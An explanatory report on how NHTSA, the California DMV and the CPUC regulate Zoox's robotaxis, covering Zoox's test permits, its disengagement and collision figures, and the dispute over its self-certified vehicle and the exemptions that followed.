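# Zoox's California Permits and the Division of State and Federal Oversight

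## Which agencies must approve a robotaxi in California, and what does each decide?

Zoox is an American company that builds robotaxis, cars that carry passengers without a human driver. It is based in Foster City, south of San Francisco, and belongs to Amazon, which bought it for $1.2 billion. Zoox has run two kinds of vehicle in California. One is the Toyota Highlander, an ordinary sport utility vehicle that Zoox fits with sensors and uses for testing. It keeps its steering wheel and pedals so that a trained safety driver can take over. The other is Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi, a boxy car with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat. Zoox has offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. According to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026), Zoox had counted more than half a million riders by July 2026.

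Three agencies must approve a robotaxi before it can carry paying passengers in California. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides whether the vehicle's design is lawful. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry the public and whether it may charge for rides.

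None of these approvals replaces another. When NHTSA cleared the purpose-built robotaxi for commercial use in July 2026, Funk noted that Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides.

For an ordinary limousine, the federal government regulates the car, and the state licenses the driver and the company. In a robotaxi, the driver is software that the manufacturer builds into the car, so federal regulation of the vehicle overlaps with state regulation of the driving.

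### NHTSA: is the vehicle lawful?

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover features such as brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets every applicable standard, attaches a label saying so, and may then sell it without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA checks afterwards by buying and testing some models and investigating suspected defects and violations, and it can order a recall. In European countries, by contrast, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it.

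Because the manufacturer itself certifies that a car is lawful, NHTSA may disagree when the car is already on public roads, as happened with Zoox's robotaxi. A manufacturer whose design omits something a standard requires cannot certify the car and must ask NHTSA for an exemption. NHTSA decides on exemptions in advance, and it can cap the number of vehicles and attach conditions. Zoox received one exemption for demonstrations in August 2025 and another for commercial use in July 2026.

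NHTSA does not decide which streets a car may use or whether a company may sell rides in it. If a federal standard already covers a feature, California may set its own design standard for that feature only if it is identical to the federal one.

### The DMV: may it drive itself here?

The DMV's authority comes from Senate Bill 1298, a 2012 state law that added section 38750 to the Vehicle Code. A vehicle may operate in autonomous mode on California's public roads only as that section and the DMV's regulations allow. The regulations created three permits. The rules for testing with a safety driver took effect in September 2014, and those for driverless testing and for deployment took effect in April 2018, according to the California DMV (2020).

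The *testing permit* comes first and requires no earlier autonomous-vehicle permit. It is valid statewide and covers vehicles with a safety driver in the driver's seat who watches the road and the system and can take over immediately.

The *driverless testing permit* covers vehicles with nobody at the wheel, but only within an "operational design domain", meaning a stated area and range of speeds, weather and times of day. The domain can be very small. In July 2020 the California DMV let AutoX run one driverless car on specified streets around its San Jose headquarters, at no more than 45 miles per hour, in fair weather or light rain. At that time, applicants had to show $5 million in insurance or a bond, tell local governments about the planned tests, write a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and monitor the cars continuously. They also had to confirm that the vehicle met federal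 safety standards or had an exemption from NHTSA.

Members of the public may ride in both kinds of test vehicle, but only for free. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft of the current testing rules, bars charging the passenger a fee and also bars any compensation to the manufacturer. On its face, the second ban would also cover payment by a third party.

The *deployment permit* lets a company operate outside a testing program, which is how the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines deployment. The definition does not mention money. The ban on compensation for test rides no longer applies to a company with this permit, but the company still needs the CPUC's permission before it can charge passengers.

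### The DMV's new regulations of 2026

The DMV adopted a rewrite of these rules on April 28, 2026, after releasing a first draft for comment in April 2025 and revising it in December 2025 and January 2026. Some provisions took effect upon adoption, and the DMV is phasing in others. The emergency-response provisions began on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

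The rules keep the three permits and now specify their order. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then test without one, before it can apply for deployment. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the distance at 50,000 test miles per phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, whose autonomous versions California previously barred from its roads. Fifty thousand miles is limited evidence of safety, because American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet could complete both phases many times over and reveal almost nothing about its risk of a fatal crash.

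The DMV's decision depends more on the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department wants a comprehensive description of the case rather than all the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. It also explains that the department prescribes no single engineering standard because no overarching one exists for automated driving. The company therefore chooses how to argue that its system is safe, and the DMV judges the argument. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported that the December 2025 draft allowed the department to bring in outside experts to evaluate the safety case.

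The reporting rules have changed the most. Under the old rules, companies that were testing had to file a yearly count of "disengagements", meaning every time the autonomous mode switched off for any reason, and had to report collisions. Companies with a deployment permit had to report neither, according to a summary by San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA. The DMV has now dropped disengagement reports because, it says, they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with faults. For vehicles with a safety driver, companies instead report cases in which the driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from doing its part of the driving. This should give a clearer count of faults, though the company has to decide which takeovers were responses to a malfunction.

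The DMV also wants data on miles travelled and hard braking. For driverless cars, it wants data on immobilizations, which occur when a car stops and cannot continue without help. It has expanded collision reporting too. Under the December draft, companies would report system failures monthly during driverless testing and quarterly after deployment.

Other parts of the new regulations concern what happens on the street:

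- Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.
- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out of it.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending its permit.

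People now need a permit to drive the cars remotely. Remote assistants, who advise the car but do not steer or brake, do not need one, but they must hold a valid driver's license and meet the DMV's qualification and training standards (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Local governments issue none of the permits described here, but the emergency provisions give them more say than they had before. In 2028, a new state law, SB 1246, will also allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

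### The CPUC: may it carry passengers, and charge them?

The CPUC treats a robotaxi company as a "charter-party carrier", the legal category for businesses that carry people by motor vehicle for compensation. To join one of the CPUC's four autonomous-vehicle programs, a company needs both a charter-party permit and an authorization for that program. There are two pilot programs and two deployment programs, one of each with a safety driver and one without.

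The CPUC created the pilots on May 31, 2018, in Decision 18-05-043. To join, a company must hold the DMV testing permit that matches its service, with or without a safety driver. It must also attest that a vehicle typical of its planned fleet has run on California's public roads for at least 30 days under that permit. It may then carry members of the public but may not charge them for the ride, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. The driverless pilot also requires a passenger safety plan and a communication link between passengers and the company's remote staff that stays open throughout the ride.

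The CPUC began allowing fares and rides shared by strangers with its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (Decision 20-11-046, 2020), which it amended in 2021. A company must first hold the DMV's deployment permit and, as with the pilots, have operated under it for 30 days. A driverless applicant must again submit a passenger safety plan. It must also file a "Tier 3 advice letter", a formal application that CPUC staff review before they draft a resolution for the commissioners to vote on. The pilots do not require such a vote.

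Companies in all four programs send the CPUC quarterly data in addition to the reports they must file with the DMV. In its 2024 *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, the commission asked for more detail on incidents and stoppages.

Each CPUC authorization depends on a matching DMV permit and lapses automatically if the DMV suspends or revokes that permit. A DMV permit does not depend on CPUC authorization, so a company can hold one for years without any right to carry the public. The DMV's 2026 regulations did not change the CPUC's requirements, according to Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog. In August 2025 the CPUC opened its own proceeding to revise those requirements, but a year later its staff were still working from the 2020 decision. In August 2026 the CPUC (2026) approved a filing under that decision from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi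 company, which had submitted the first version in January.

### One trip under four sets of permits

Suppose a Zoox vehicle makes the same trip across San Francisco four times, and only the passenger, the safety driver and the fare vary.

| The trip | DMV permit | CPUC permission |
|---|---|---|
| (a) An employee rides, with a safety driver | Testing permit | None |
| (b) An employee rides, with no safety driver | Driverless testing permit | None |
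| (c) A member of the public rides free, with no safety driver | Driverless testing permit | Charter-party permit and driverless pilot |
| (d) A member of the public pays, with no safety driver | Deployment permit | Charter-party permit and driverless deployment |

In every row, the vehicle must also meet the federal standards or have an exemption that covers the use. Trip (a) must use a Highlander because the purpose-built robotaxi has no seat for a safety driver.

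Carrying the employee in trips (a) and (b) requires nothing from the CPUC because of who the passenger is. The law defines a charter-party carrier by compensation, but the missing fare doesn't explain the difference, since trip (c) is also free and does require a CPUC permit. In its instructions for applicants, the CPUC (2024) applies its programs to companies that carry "members of the public". It excludes the manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees from that term, so an employee in the back seat counts as part of the test.

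The word "designee" probably leaves only a small loophole. The DMV's testing rules define a designee as someone the manufacturer has named to the department as authorized to drive its vehicles or support them remotely. If the CPUC uses the same definition, Zoox could not make a friend or journalist a designee just by inviting them along.

Trips (c) and (d) can have the same car, route and passenger. The fare alone means the company needs a different permit from the DMV and a different authorization from the CPUC, which the commissioners must approve by vote. Zoox is at the stage of trip (c). The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists it in both pilot programs and in neither deployment program.

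## What has the California DMV allowed Zoox to test, and where?

The DMV first let Zoox test converted cars with a safety driver anywhere in the state. It then allowed testing without a safety driver in part of Foster City, and later extended that permission to the purpose-built robotaxi and to San Francisco. The DMV has published the terms of some of these approvals, but the details of others, including the 2023 approval of the robotaxi, come from Zoox.

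### The permits of 2016 and 2020

Zoox received its testing permit in March 2016, two years after it was founded. *This Startup Is the Latest to Enter the Self-Driving Race* (Chew, 2016) reports that it was the twelfth company to get one. Co-founder Tim Kentley-Klay already planned to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The testing permit requires a safety driver, so it could not cover such a car, and Zoox tested in converted Highlanders instead.

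The California DMV's current list of permit holders (2026) gives no speed limits, hours or weather conditions for testing with a safety driver. In 2019 Zoox's 58 test vehicles drove 67,015 miles in autonomous mode in San Francisco, according to company filings that VentureBeat reported.

Because the permit is statewide, Zoox could later take its Highlanders to other cities without a new permit. In April 2025, it began mapping streets in a small part of metropolitan Los Angeles with safety drivers aboard (Oitzman, 2025, *Zoox expands autonomous vehicle testing to Los Angeles*). In September 2026, it announced the same kind of testing in San Diego (Awan, 2026, *Houston and San Diego added to Zoox autonomous testing program*).

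In September 2020, Zoox became the fourth company to receive a driverless testing permit, after Waymo, Nuro and AutoX. About 60 companies could test with a safety driver at the time, according to *Amazon's Zoox Gets Green Light for Robotaxi Tests in California* (Transport Topics). The DMV allowed Zoox to test two driverless vehicles in a designated part of Foster City, according to *Calif. Issues Zoox Permit to Test Driverless Cars without Humans* (Automotive Fleet, 2020). The vehicles could use streets with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour in fair weather, which for the DMV includes light rain and fog. AutoX had received a permit for one car on much the same terms two months earlier.

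Neither Transport Topics nor VentureBeat mentioned a limit on hours or named the car model. The two cars were presumably Highlanders, because Zoox later needed an extension of this permit to drive its purpose-built robotaxi on public roads.

### The Foster City shuttle

In February 2023 the DMV allowed Zoox to test its purpose-built robotaxi on public roads. News reports, such as Engadget's *Amazon's Zoox is now operating its purpose-built autonomous taxi on public roads*, said that Zoox had received a testing permit. In a press fact sheet, Zoox (2023) more precisely described the approval as an extension of the driverless permit it already held.

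The robotaxi ran as a shuttle between Zoox's two main office buildings in Foster City, about one mile each way on public streets. It could carry four people at up to 35 miles per hour. It had to turn left and right, obey traffic lights and deal with cyclists, pedestrians and other vehicles. It could make the trip empty, according to Freethink's *Zoox deploys first-of-their-kind robotaxis in California*.

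Only full-time Zoox employees could ride, and they paid nothing. The first run was on February 11, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that employees would be able to use the shuttle during business hours starting that spring. Zoox said in a statement quoted by Just Auto that dozens of employees had taken their first rides. Neither Zoox's fact sheet nor its press release gives the number of cars or any weather limits.

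The press release, which Coastside Buzz's *The Future on the Coastside?* (2023) reprinted in full, gives few details of how Zoox prepared. Zoox reported that it had completed "rigorous testing on private roads" and had itself certified that the robotaxi met federal safety standards, a certification NHTSA later disputed. It gave no mileage, results or failures from the private roads. Companies also leave private-road tests out of their annual reports to the DMV, so the public could not find those details there, though the DMV may have seen more.

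Zoox had years of public-road experience with its Highlanders. A spokesperson said in November 2024 that the robotaxi used the same sensor architecture as the test fleet, according to California Insider's *Zoox Robotaxis to Roam San Francisco*. The Highlanders' miles are therefore useful evidence about how well the system perceives traffic, but weaker evidence about the robotaxi's brakes, steering and body, which no safety driver could have tested on public roads because the robotaxi has no driver's seat.

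Zoox said in its press release that employees would ride first "in compliance with the California DMV permit" and that the public would follow after the company received further government clearances. The DMV may have limited this approval to employees, but Zoox also had other reasons to start with them. It could carry them without the CPUC's permission, and the shuttle let it start accumulating the 30 days of driving that the CPUC's driverless pilot requires.

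Zoox called the February 11 run the first time that a purpose-built robotaxi without traditional controls had carried passengers on open public roads. As Freethink pointed out, Waymo had been carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020 and Cruise, another robotaxi company, since 2022, but both used standard cars fitted with autonomous equipment. In its fact sheet, Zoox also claims that this was the first purpose-built robotaxi *complying with the federal standards* to run on public roads without a safety driver. That claim depends on the disputed certification.

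### San Francisco

By November 2024 Zoox was also testing the purpose-built robotaxi in San Francisco, the spokesperson said. According to the California DMV's (2025) list of permit holders, updated on March 17, 2025, Zoox could test without a safety driver at up to 40 miles per hour in Foster City and up to 45 in part of San Francisco's South of Market district (SoMa). The SoMa area was bounded by Mission, 5th, Brannan and 15th Streets. In both places Zoox could test at any time of day or night, in clear conditions, light rain and fog.

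The robotaxi had gone from a fixed one-mile shuttle route during business hours to part of a dense city district at all hours. The weather terms were essentially the same as in 2020, and the speed limit was well below the 75 miles per hour that Zoox says the robotaxi can reach. According to the same list, Waymo could test in all weather and at all speeds across large parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

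The later growth is easier to follow through the area where Zoox offers rides, which the company publishes. The DMV must have approved at least this area, because Zoox may not drive without a safety driver outside the approved area. The approved area may be larger, since Zoox can choose to serve only part of it.

Zoox's robotaxi service covers much of San Francisco. When Zoox began inviting the public to ride free there in late 2025, the service covered most of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District, according to The Robot Report. In December 2026 Zoox added Parkmerced, Bayview, the Sunset, the Richmond, West Portal, the Presidio, the Haight and Bernal Heights, according to a company press release reported in *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026).

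Zoox extended its operating hours at the same time. The DMV had allowed driving around the clock in the original part of SoMa since March 2025 or earlier, so it had not been limiting Zoox's hours, at least in that area.

By November 5, 2026, the California DMV also listed Zoox among the companies authorized for deployment. Zoox did not yet have that permission in late July, according to Quartz (2026). The deployment permit alone did not allow Zoox to charge fares.

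### Santa Monica

In November 2026 Zoox began driving the purpose-built robotaxi in Santa Monica, its first location in the Los Angeles area. At first only employees and their families and friends could ride (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). Zoox plans to open a waiting list for Los Angeles in 2027, before admitting members of the public through its early-rider program.

By then, Zoox had spent about a year and a half using its test fleet in Los Angeles to map streets and study local driving habits and weather. The order was the same as in the Bay Area, with Highlanders first, then the robotaxi with employees aboard, then the public. In Los Angeles, however, families and friends may ride from the start. They probably count as the public under the CPUC's rules, so Zoox presumably relies on its participation in the driverless pilot to carry them.

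The city of Santa Monica could not grant or refuse a permit. Its city manager, Oliver Chi, welcomed what he called a "measured, collaborative approach" and said the city expected high standards. The city has more say over land use, the subject of its dispute with Waymo. After neighbors complained about beeping, glare and cars queuing in alleys, the council voted in November 2025 to declare overnight operations at two Waymo charging lots a public nuisance. Waymo and the city then sued each other.

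### Test miles and disengagements

The last annual disengagement reports under the old rules cover the twelve months to November 30, 2025. Zoox reported 1,213,646 test miles and 20 disengagements, or one for every 60,682 miles, according to *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a tally by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. That mileage is about eighteen times what Zoox reported for 2019.

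These numbers probably describe the Highlanders rather than the purpose-built robotaxi. Consumer Watchdog ranks Waymo, Zoox and Nuro among the companies that drove the most, but its totals for the three add up to 4.7 million miles. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives a statewide total of more than 9 million. Consumer Watchdog's tally most likely covers only cars with a safety driver. The DMV had counted those miles separately the year before, and its *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in* (2025) lists 3,945,171 miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without.

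Even if the mileage includes driverless cars, the disengagement count mainly records safety drivers taking over. The purpose-built robotaxi has no safety driver, so a trip in which it performed badly might add nothing to the count.

Consumer Watchdog used the reports to compare companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
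| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

At face value, Zoox's system needed a human a third as often as Waymo's. Zoox's rate is based on only 20 disengagements, so chance could have affected it. If disengagements occur at random at a steady rate, a count of 20 is consistent with one every 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Even 39,000 miles is about twice Waymo's figure, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

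That still doesn't show that Zoox's system drives better. One company may test on harder streets than another. It may also tell its safety drivers to take over sooner, which makes testing safer but worsens its statistics. Companies also have considerable leeway in what they report, which can make the results misleading, according to TechYes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*. The DMV says that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

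The figures are more useful for following one company over time, if its routes and reporting habits stay roughly the same. Consumer Watchdog noted that Zoox's rate improved between 2024 and 2025. The improvement may have come from better software or easier driving, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

This mileage also can't show much about the worst outcomes. Consumer Watchdog quotes the research organization RAND, which concluded that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. At the average American death rate, 1.2 million miles of ordinary driving would carry a 1 to 2 percent chance of a death.

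### Collisions

Companies testing under the old rules had ten days to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death. As of January 9, 2026, the California DMV (2026) list of these reports contained 40 from Zoox for the same twelve months as the disengagement figures.

Zoox thus reported twice as many collisions as disengagements. The two counts measure different things. A collision can happen without any failure of the automated system, and a simple count does not separate such crashes from those that Zoox caused. In August 2025, for example, an SUV failed to yield and hit the side of a Zoox Highlander that was driving itself through Santa Monica at 10 miles per hour. The safety driver took over, braked and steered away but could not avoid the impact, according to the federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Nobody reported an injury.

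Dividing 1.2 million miles by 40 collisions also wouldn't give a reliable crash rate for Zoox, because the collisions may include driverless cars whose miles the tally leaves out. Comparing Zoox with human drivers is harder still, because people often don't report minor scrapes that an autonomous-vehicle company must. A fair comparison would need the complete mileage, the severity of each crash and a human benchmark for similar streets. The DMV's list gives only the company and date of each collision, and further details are in the individual reports.

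### Keeping or replacing the disengagement count

*CA AB3061*, a 2024 bill in the California Legislature, made the case for broad public reporting. It noted that the DMV stopped collecting data once a company moved from testing to deployment, even as driverless cars were blocking intersections and obstructing emergency vehicles. The bill would have required companies to report disengagements, collisions and traffic violations from July 31, 2025, including those of deployed cars. However, the DMV confirmed in February 2026 that companies did not have to report disengagements for deployed cars.

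The DMV instead replaced the count in its 2026 regulations. The new figures will not continue the old series, which went back to 2014. But the old measure depended on a safety driver, so it would have become less informative as Zoox moved to cars without one. The DMV now collects data on immobilizations, which can happen to any driverless car and correspond more closely to the blocked streets that worried the bill's sponsors.

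The new measures also have gaps. The definition the DMV proposed in February 2026 counts hard-braking events only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, so it would miss a robotaxi that repeatedly brakes hard on slower city streets. To count, the car must also slow at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and lose at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 miles per hour.

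The public should get more current information. Companies now report test miles and system failures every month and collisions within five days, according to the California DMV (2026) reporting instructions. The February proposal also extended the reporting of miles, immobilizations and system failures to deployed vehicles, so Zoox's cars would stay in the DMV's data when they moved from testing to deployment.

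## How did Zoox run a car with no steering wheel while its federal compliance was in dispute?

In 2022 Zoox declared that its purpose-built robotaxi met every applicable federal safety standard. The California DMV accepted that declaration and let the car onto public roads. NHTSA questioned the declaration within months, but Zoox kept running the cars during the dispute, which lasted almost three years. The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA exempted the cars without ruling on whether they had complied before.

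The dispute was mainly about equipment for human drivers. Federal standards call for windshield wipers, mirrors and a brake pedal, and the robotaxi has none of them. The missing steering wheel was not a violation in itself, because NHTSA had changed its standards in 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors* (2025).

### What California required

The state rule on driverless testing is section 227.38 of the California Code of Regulations, *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver*. It relies heavily on the manufacturer's own certifications. According to CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must certify that the vehicle meets all federal safety standards or show that NHTSA has exempted it. California's deployment rules also depend on federal certification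 or an exemption.

Zoox had no exemption in February 2023, when the DMV allowed the Foster City shuttle. It relied on its self-certification to get the permit, according to InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut*. Self-certification was the evidence of federal compliance that the rule required, and the DMV did not have to check it against test results. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the department tells an applicant within ten days whether its application is complete and approves the application once it is "sufficient".

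The DMV took this approach because the federal government is responsible for vehicle safety, as the agency explained when it proposed the driverless rules, Automotive Fleet reported. But NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance either. When the robotaxi first carried employees on public streets, no government agency had confirmed that it met the standards, and NHTSA was already asking Zoox to justify its claim that it did.

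### Zoox's argument

Zoox certified the robotaxi on June 30, 2022, and announced it in July. Cruise, then a competitor, had instead applied to NHTSA for an exemption for its own car without manual controls. An exemption limits how many vehicles a company may build and for how long. Zoox's co-founder Jesse Levinson said that certifying the car would let the company "control our own destiny" and deploy at scale, according to McCormick's *Zoox Gets its Drivers' License*. Zoox also had reason to doubt that it would get an exemption, since NHTSA had never granted one for an autonomous passenger vehicle.

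Zoox (2022) explained how it had assessed the robotaxi's compliance with federal standards in a sworn reply to NHTSA in November 2022. It classified the robotaxi as a passenger car, listed the standards for passenger cars, and decided which requirements applied to its design. It used NHTSA's published test procedures as written for twenty standards and with minor adjustments for four. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls but otherwise left the test unchanged.

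When a standard appeared to require a particular piece of hardware, Zoox considered what safety purpose the hardware served and how NHTSA had treated new technology before. It cited a 1999 letter in which the agency accepted a hybrid car's automatic engine restart, although a literal reading of the standard would have ruled it out. In a 2016 letter, NHTSA had read a reference to the brake being "depressed" as allowing the car to apply the brake itself. Zoox also pointed out that the law defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of *performance*, and took this as a reason not to insist on a specific design.

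By this reasoning, wipers let a human see the road through the windshield, so a car that detects the road with external sensors doesn't need them. Zoox had made this point publicly, saying "Zoox isn't a car", even though it had certified the vehicle as a passenger car.

Zoox and NHTSA both relied on a notice the agency issued in December 2020. Zoox quoted a passage that lets a manufacturer certify a vehicle in good faith, using reasonable care, even if NHTSA cannot run its exact test on it. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* cited the notice to support the agency's position that a car without a brake pedal could not be certified under the braking standard. The two passages are compatible if being unable to run a test is different from lacking a required part. Under the wiper standard, for example, each vehicle "shall have" a power-driven wiping system. Zoox's argument was a good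 reason to change such a rule, but it was harder to defend as an interpretation of the existing rule.

### NHTSA's inquiry and inspection

NHTSA sent Zoox the Special Order, a formal demand for information, on September 6, 2022. The agency asked about five standards by number. It also asked who or what Zoox considered the driver, since federal rules define a driver as the occupant sitting behind the steering control.

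Zoox's answers did not satisfy the agency, which opened inquiry AQ23001 on March 3, 2023, less than three weeks after the shuttle's first run. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) states that the inquiry would examine how far the certification depended on test procedures Zoox had devised, or on Zoox's own decisions that certain standards did not apply. Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, called the inquiry "an expected next step" and said NHTSA had made no accusations, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Probes Zoox Self-Certification Process*.

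In 2024 three NHTSA employees went to a Zoox facility in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. That December the agency sent Zoox their inspection report, which listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. NHTSA did not publish the report, but the Washington Post obtained it from state regulators, and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the story in March 2025.

The news story describes five of the problems but doesn't give the standards' numbers. The table matches these problems to the standards on those subjects, and to the eight standards that NHTSA waived in 2026.

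| Federal standard | NHTSA asked about it in 2022 | Problem described in the 2025 news story | 2026 exemption covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | Yes | | No |
| 103, windshield defrosting and defogging | | No defogger | Yes |
| 104, windshield wiping and washing | Yes | No wipers | Yes |
| 108, lamps and signals | Yes | | Yes |
| 111, rear visibility | Yes | No rearview mirrors | Yes |
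| 135, brakes | Yes | No brake pedal | Yes |
| 201, interior impact protection | | | Yes |
| 205, glass | | Wrong type of windshield glass | Yes |
| 208, occupant crash protection | | | Yes |

The exemption waives only parts of these standards. In standards 201 and 208, those parts probably concern sun visors and warning labels, because those are what NHTSA plans to change in the two standards for autonomous cars.

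The type of glass can matter to passengers in a crash, which made it a different kind of problem from the mirrors and wipers. The driving software doesn't use mirrors, so it can drive without them. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, said the mistake raised the question of what else crash tests might reveal. The findings did not cover how well the car drove, and Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies autonomous vehicles, cautioned that they did not necessarily make it unsafe.

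The California DMV also had a copy of the inspection report. Wansley said he did not see how the department could let Zoox keep testing the vehicle without an exemption from NHTSA. The DMV replied that it knew of the ongoing federal review and referred other questions to NHTSA and Zoox.

The permit depended on Zoox's certification, and the DMV now had written findings from federal inspectors that contradicted that certification. The DMV could still argue that "apparent" noncompliance was not a final federal decision. That same month, it still listed Zoox as permitted to test without a safety driver in Foster City and San Francisco.

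### The demonstration exemption of August 2025

Under section 30114(a) of title 49 of the US Code, NHTSA can exempt vehicles from the federal standards for purposes such as research and demonstrations. It had historically used this power for imported vehicles, including 347 with automated driving systems between 2016 and 2024. In April 2025 it opened the program to American-built vehicles, which allowed Zoox to seek an exemption that had not been available to it in 2022.

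Zoox applied for an exemption on June 5, 2025. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but acknowledged that NHTSA disagreed. It also wrote that it understood it would keep its existing robotaxis on public roads while the agency considered the request.

NHTSA (2025) granted the exemption on August 4, in a letter with 28 conditions. Among them were these:

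- Zoox could not use the cars to earn revenue from fares.
- It could operate only the listed vehicles, on approved roads, and no more than 50 at a time until it had filed a full month's report and met with NHTSA.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the cars were running, ready to make any of them stop or pull over.
- Zoox had to report crashes and injuries within one business day. It had five business days to report other incidents, such as a car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes.
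- The cars had to carry labels warning that they were exempt from federal standards, and Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that they complied.

NHTSA normally has no authority over a robotaxi's routes or fares, but here it could control both because Zoox needed the exemption. NHTSA's letter limited the cars to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco. The DMV's list from that March allowed up to 45 in the approved part of SoMa, so the cars had to follow the lower federal limit there. The letter also required Zoox to hold any necessary state permits and to send NHTSA copies of the periodic safety reports it filed with state or local permitting authorities.

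NHTSA closed AQ23001 the same day. The inquiry had grown from one vehicle to 64. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the exemption as the reason for the closure and notes that Zoox had been "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such cars itself. The exemption did not cover certain 2023 model-year vehicles, which Zoox had taken off public roads. The one car under investigation in March 2023 was from that model year, so the robotaxi that first carried employees in Foster City was probably never exempt.

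Whether the earlier driving was legal remained unresolved. The letter gave Zoox permission for the year ahead but did not approve the previous two and a half years of driving. NHTSA did not issue a final decision that the cars had violated the standards, nor did it withdraw its inspectors' findings. Zoox removed its compliance statements because the exemption required it to, without conceding that they had been false.

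Federal law forbids a manufacturer to certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know the certificate is materially false or misleading. Zoox knew NHTSA's view on brake pedals, because it had disagreed with that view in a public comment filed in January 2021. Whether Zoox therefore had "reason to know" its certificate was false depends on whether its own reading of the standards was reasonable, and NHTSA closed the inquiry without deciding that.

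The same question remains unresolved in California. If the state rule required only that Zoox make the certification, Zoox met it. If the certification also had to be correct, whether Zoox complied depends on the federal question NHTSA left open. From August 2025, the issue no longer affected new trips because Zoox could show the DMV an exemption instead.

### The commercial exemption of July 2026

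The demonstration exemption lasted one year and barred Zoox from charging fares. On August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after receiving it, Zoox petitioned for a commercial exemption under Part 555 of NHTSA's rules. An applicant must meet at least one of four legal grounds, and NHTSA must find that the exemption serves the public interest, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox applied on the ground that its car was at least as safe overall as one that met all the standards.

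NHTSA invited public comments from March 2026 until April 10 through the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce urged approval on grounds of competition. In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, Crenshaw wrote that China led in the number of autonomous vehicles and the miles they had driven, and that supporting applications like Zoox's would help the United States keep its leadership in the industry. This argument concerns the public interest, but not whether the car is as safe as a compliant one. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favors free markets, also supported the petition.

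The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a coalition of transport unions, took the other side in its letter *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026).

NHTSA announced Zoox's Part 555 exemption on July 30, 2026. The exemption took effect the next day, four days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire. It lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, the most the law allows. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it was NHTSA's second Part 555 exemption for an autonomous vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers. NHTSA also changed its rules so that a Part 555 exemption could cover vehicles built before it was granted.

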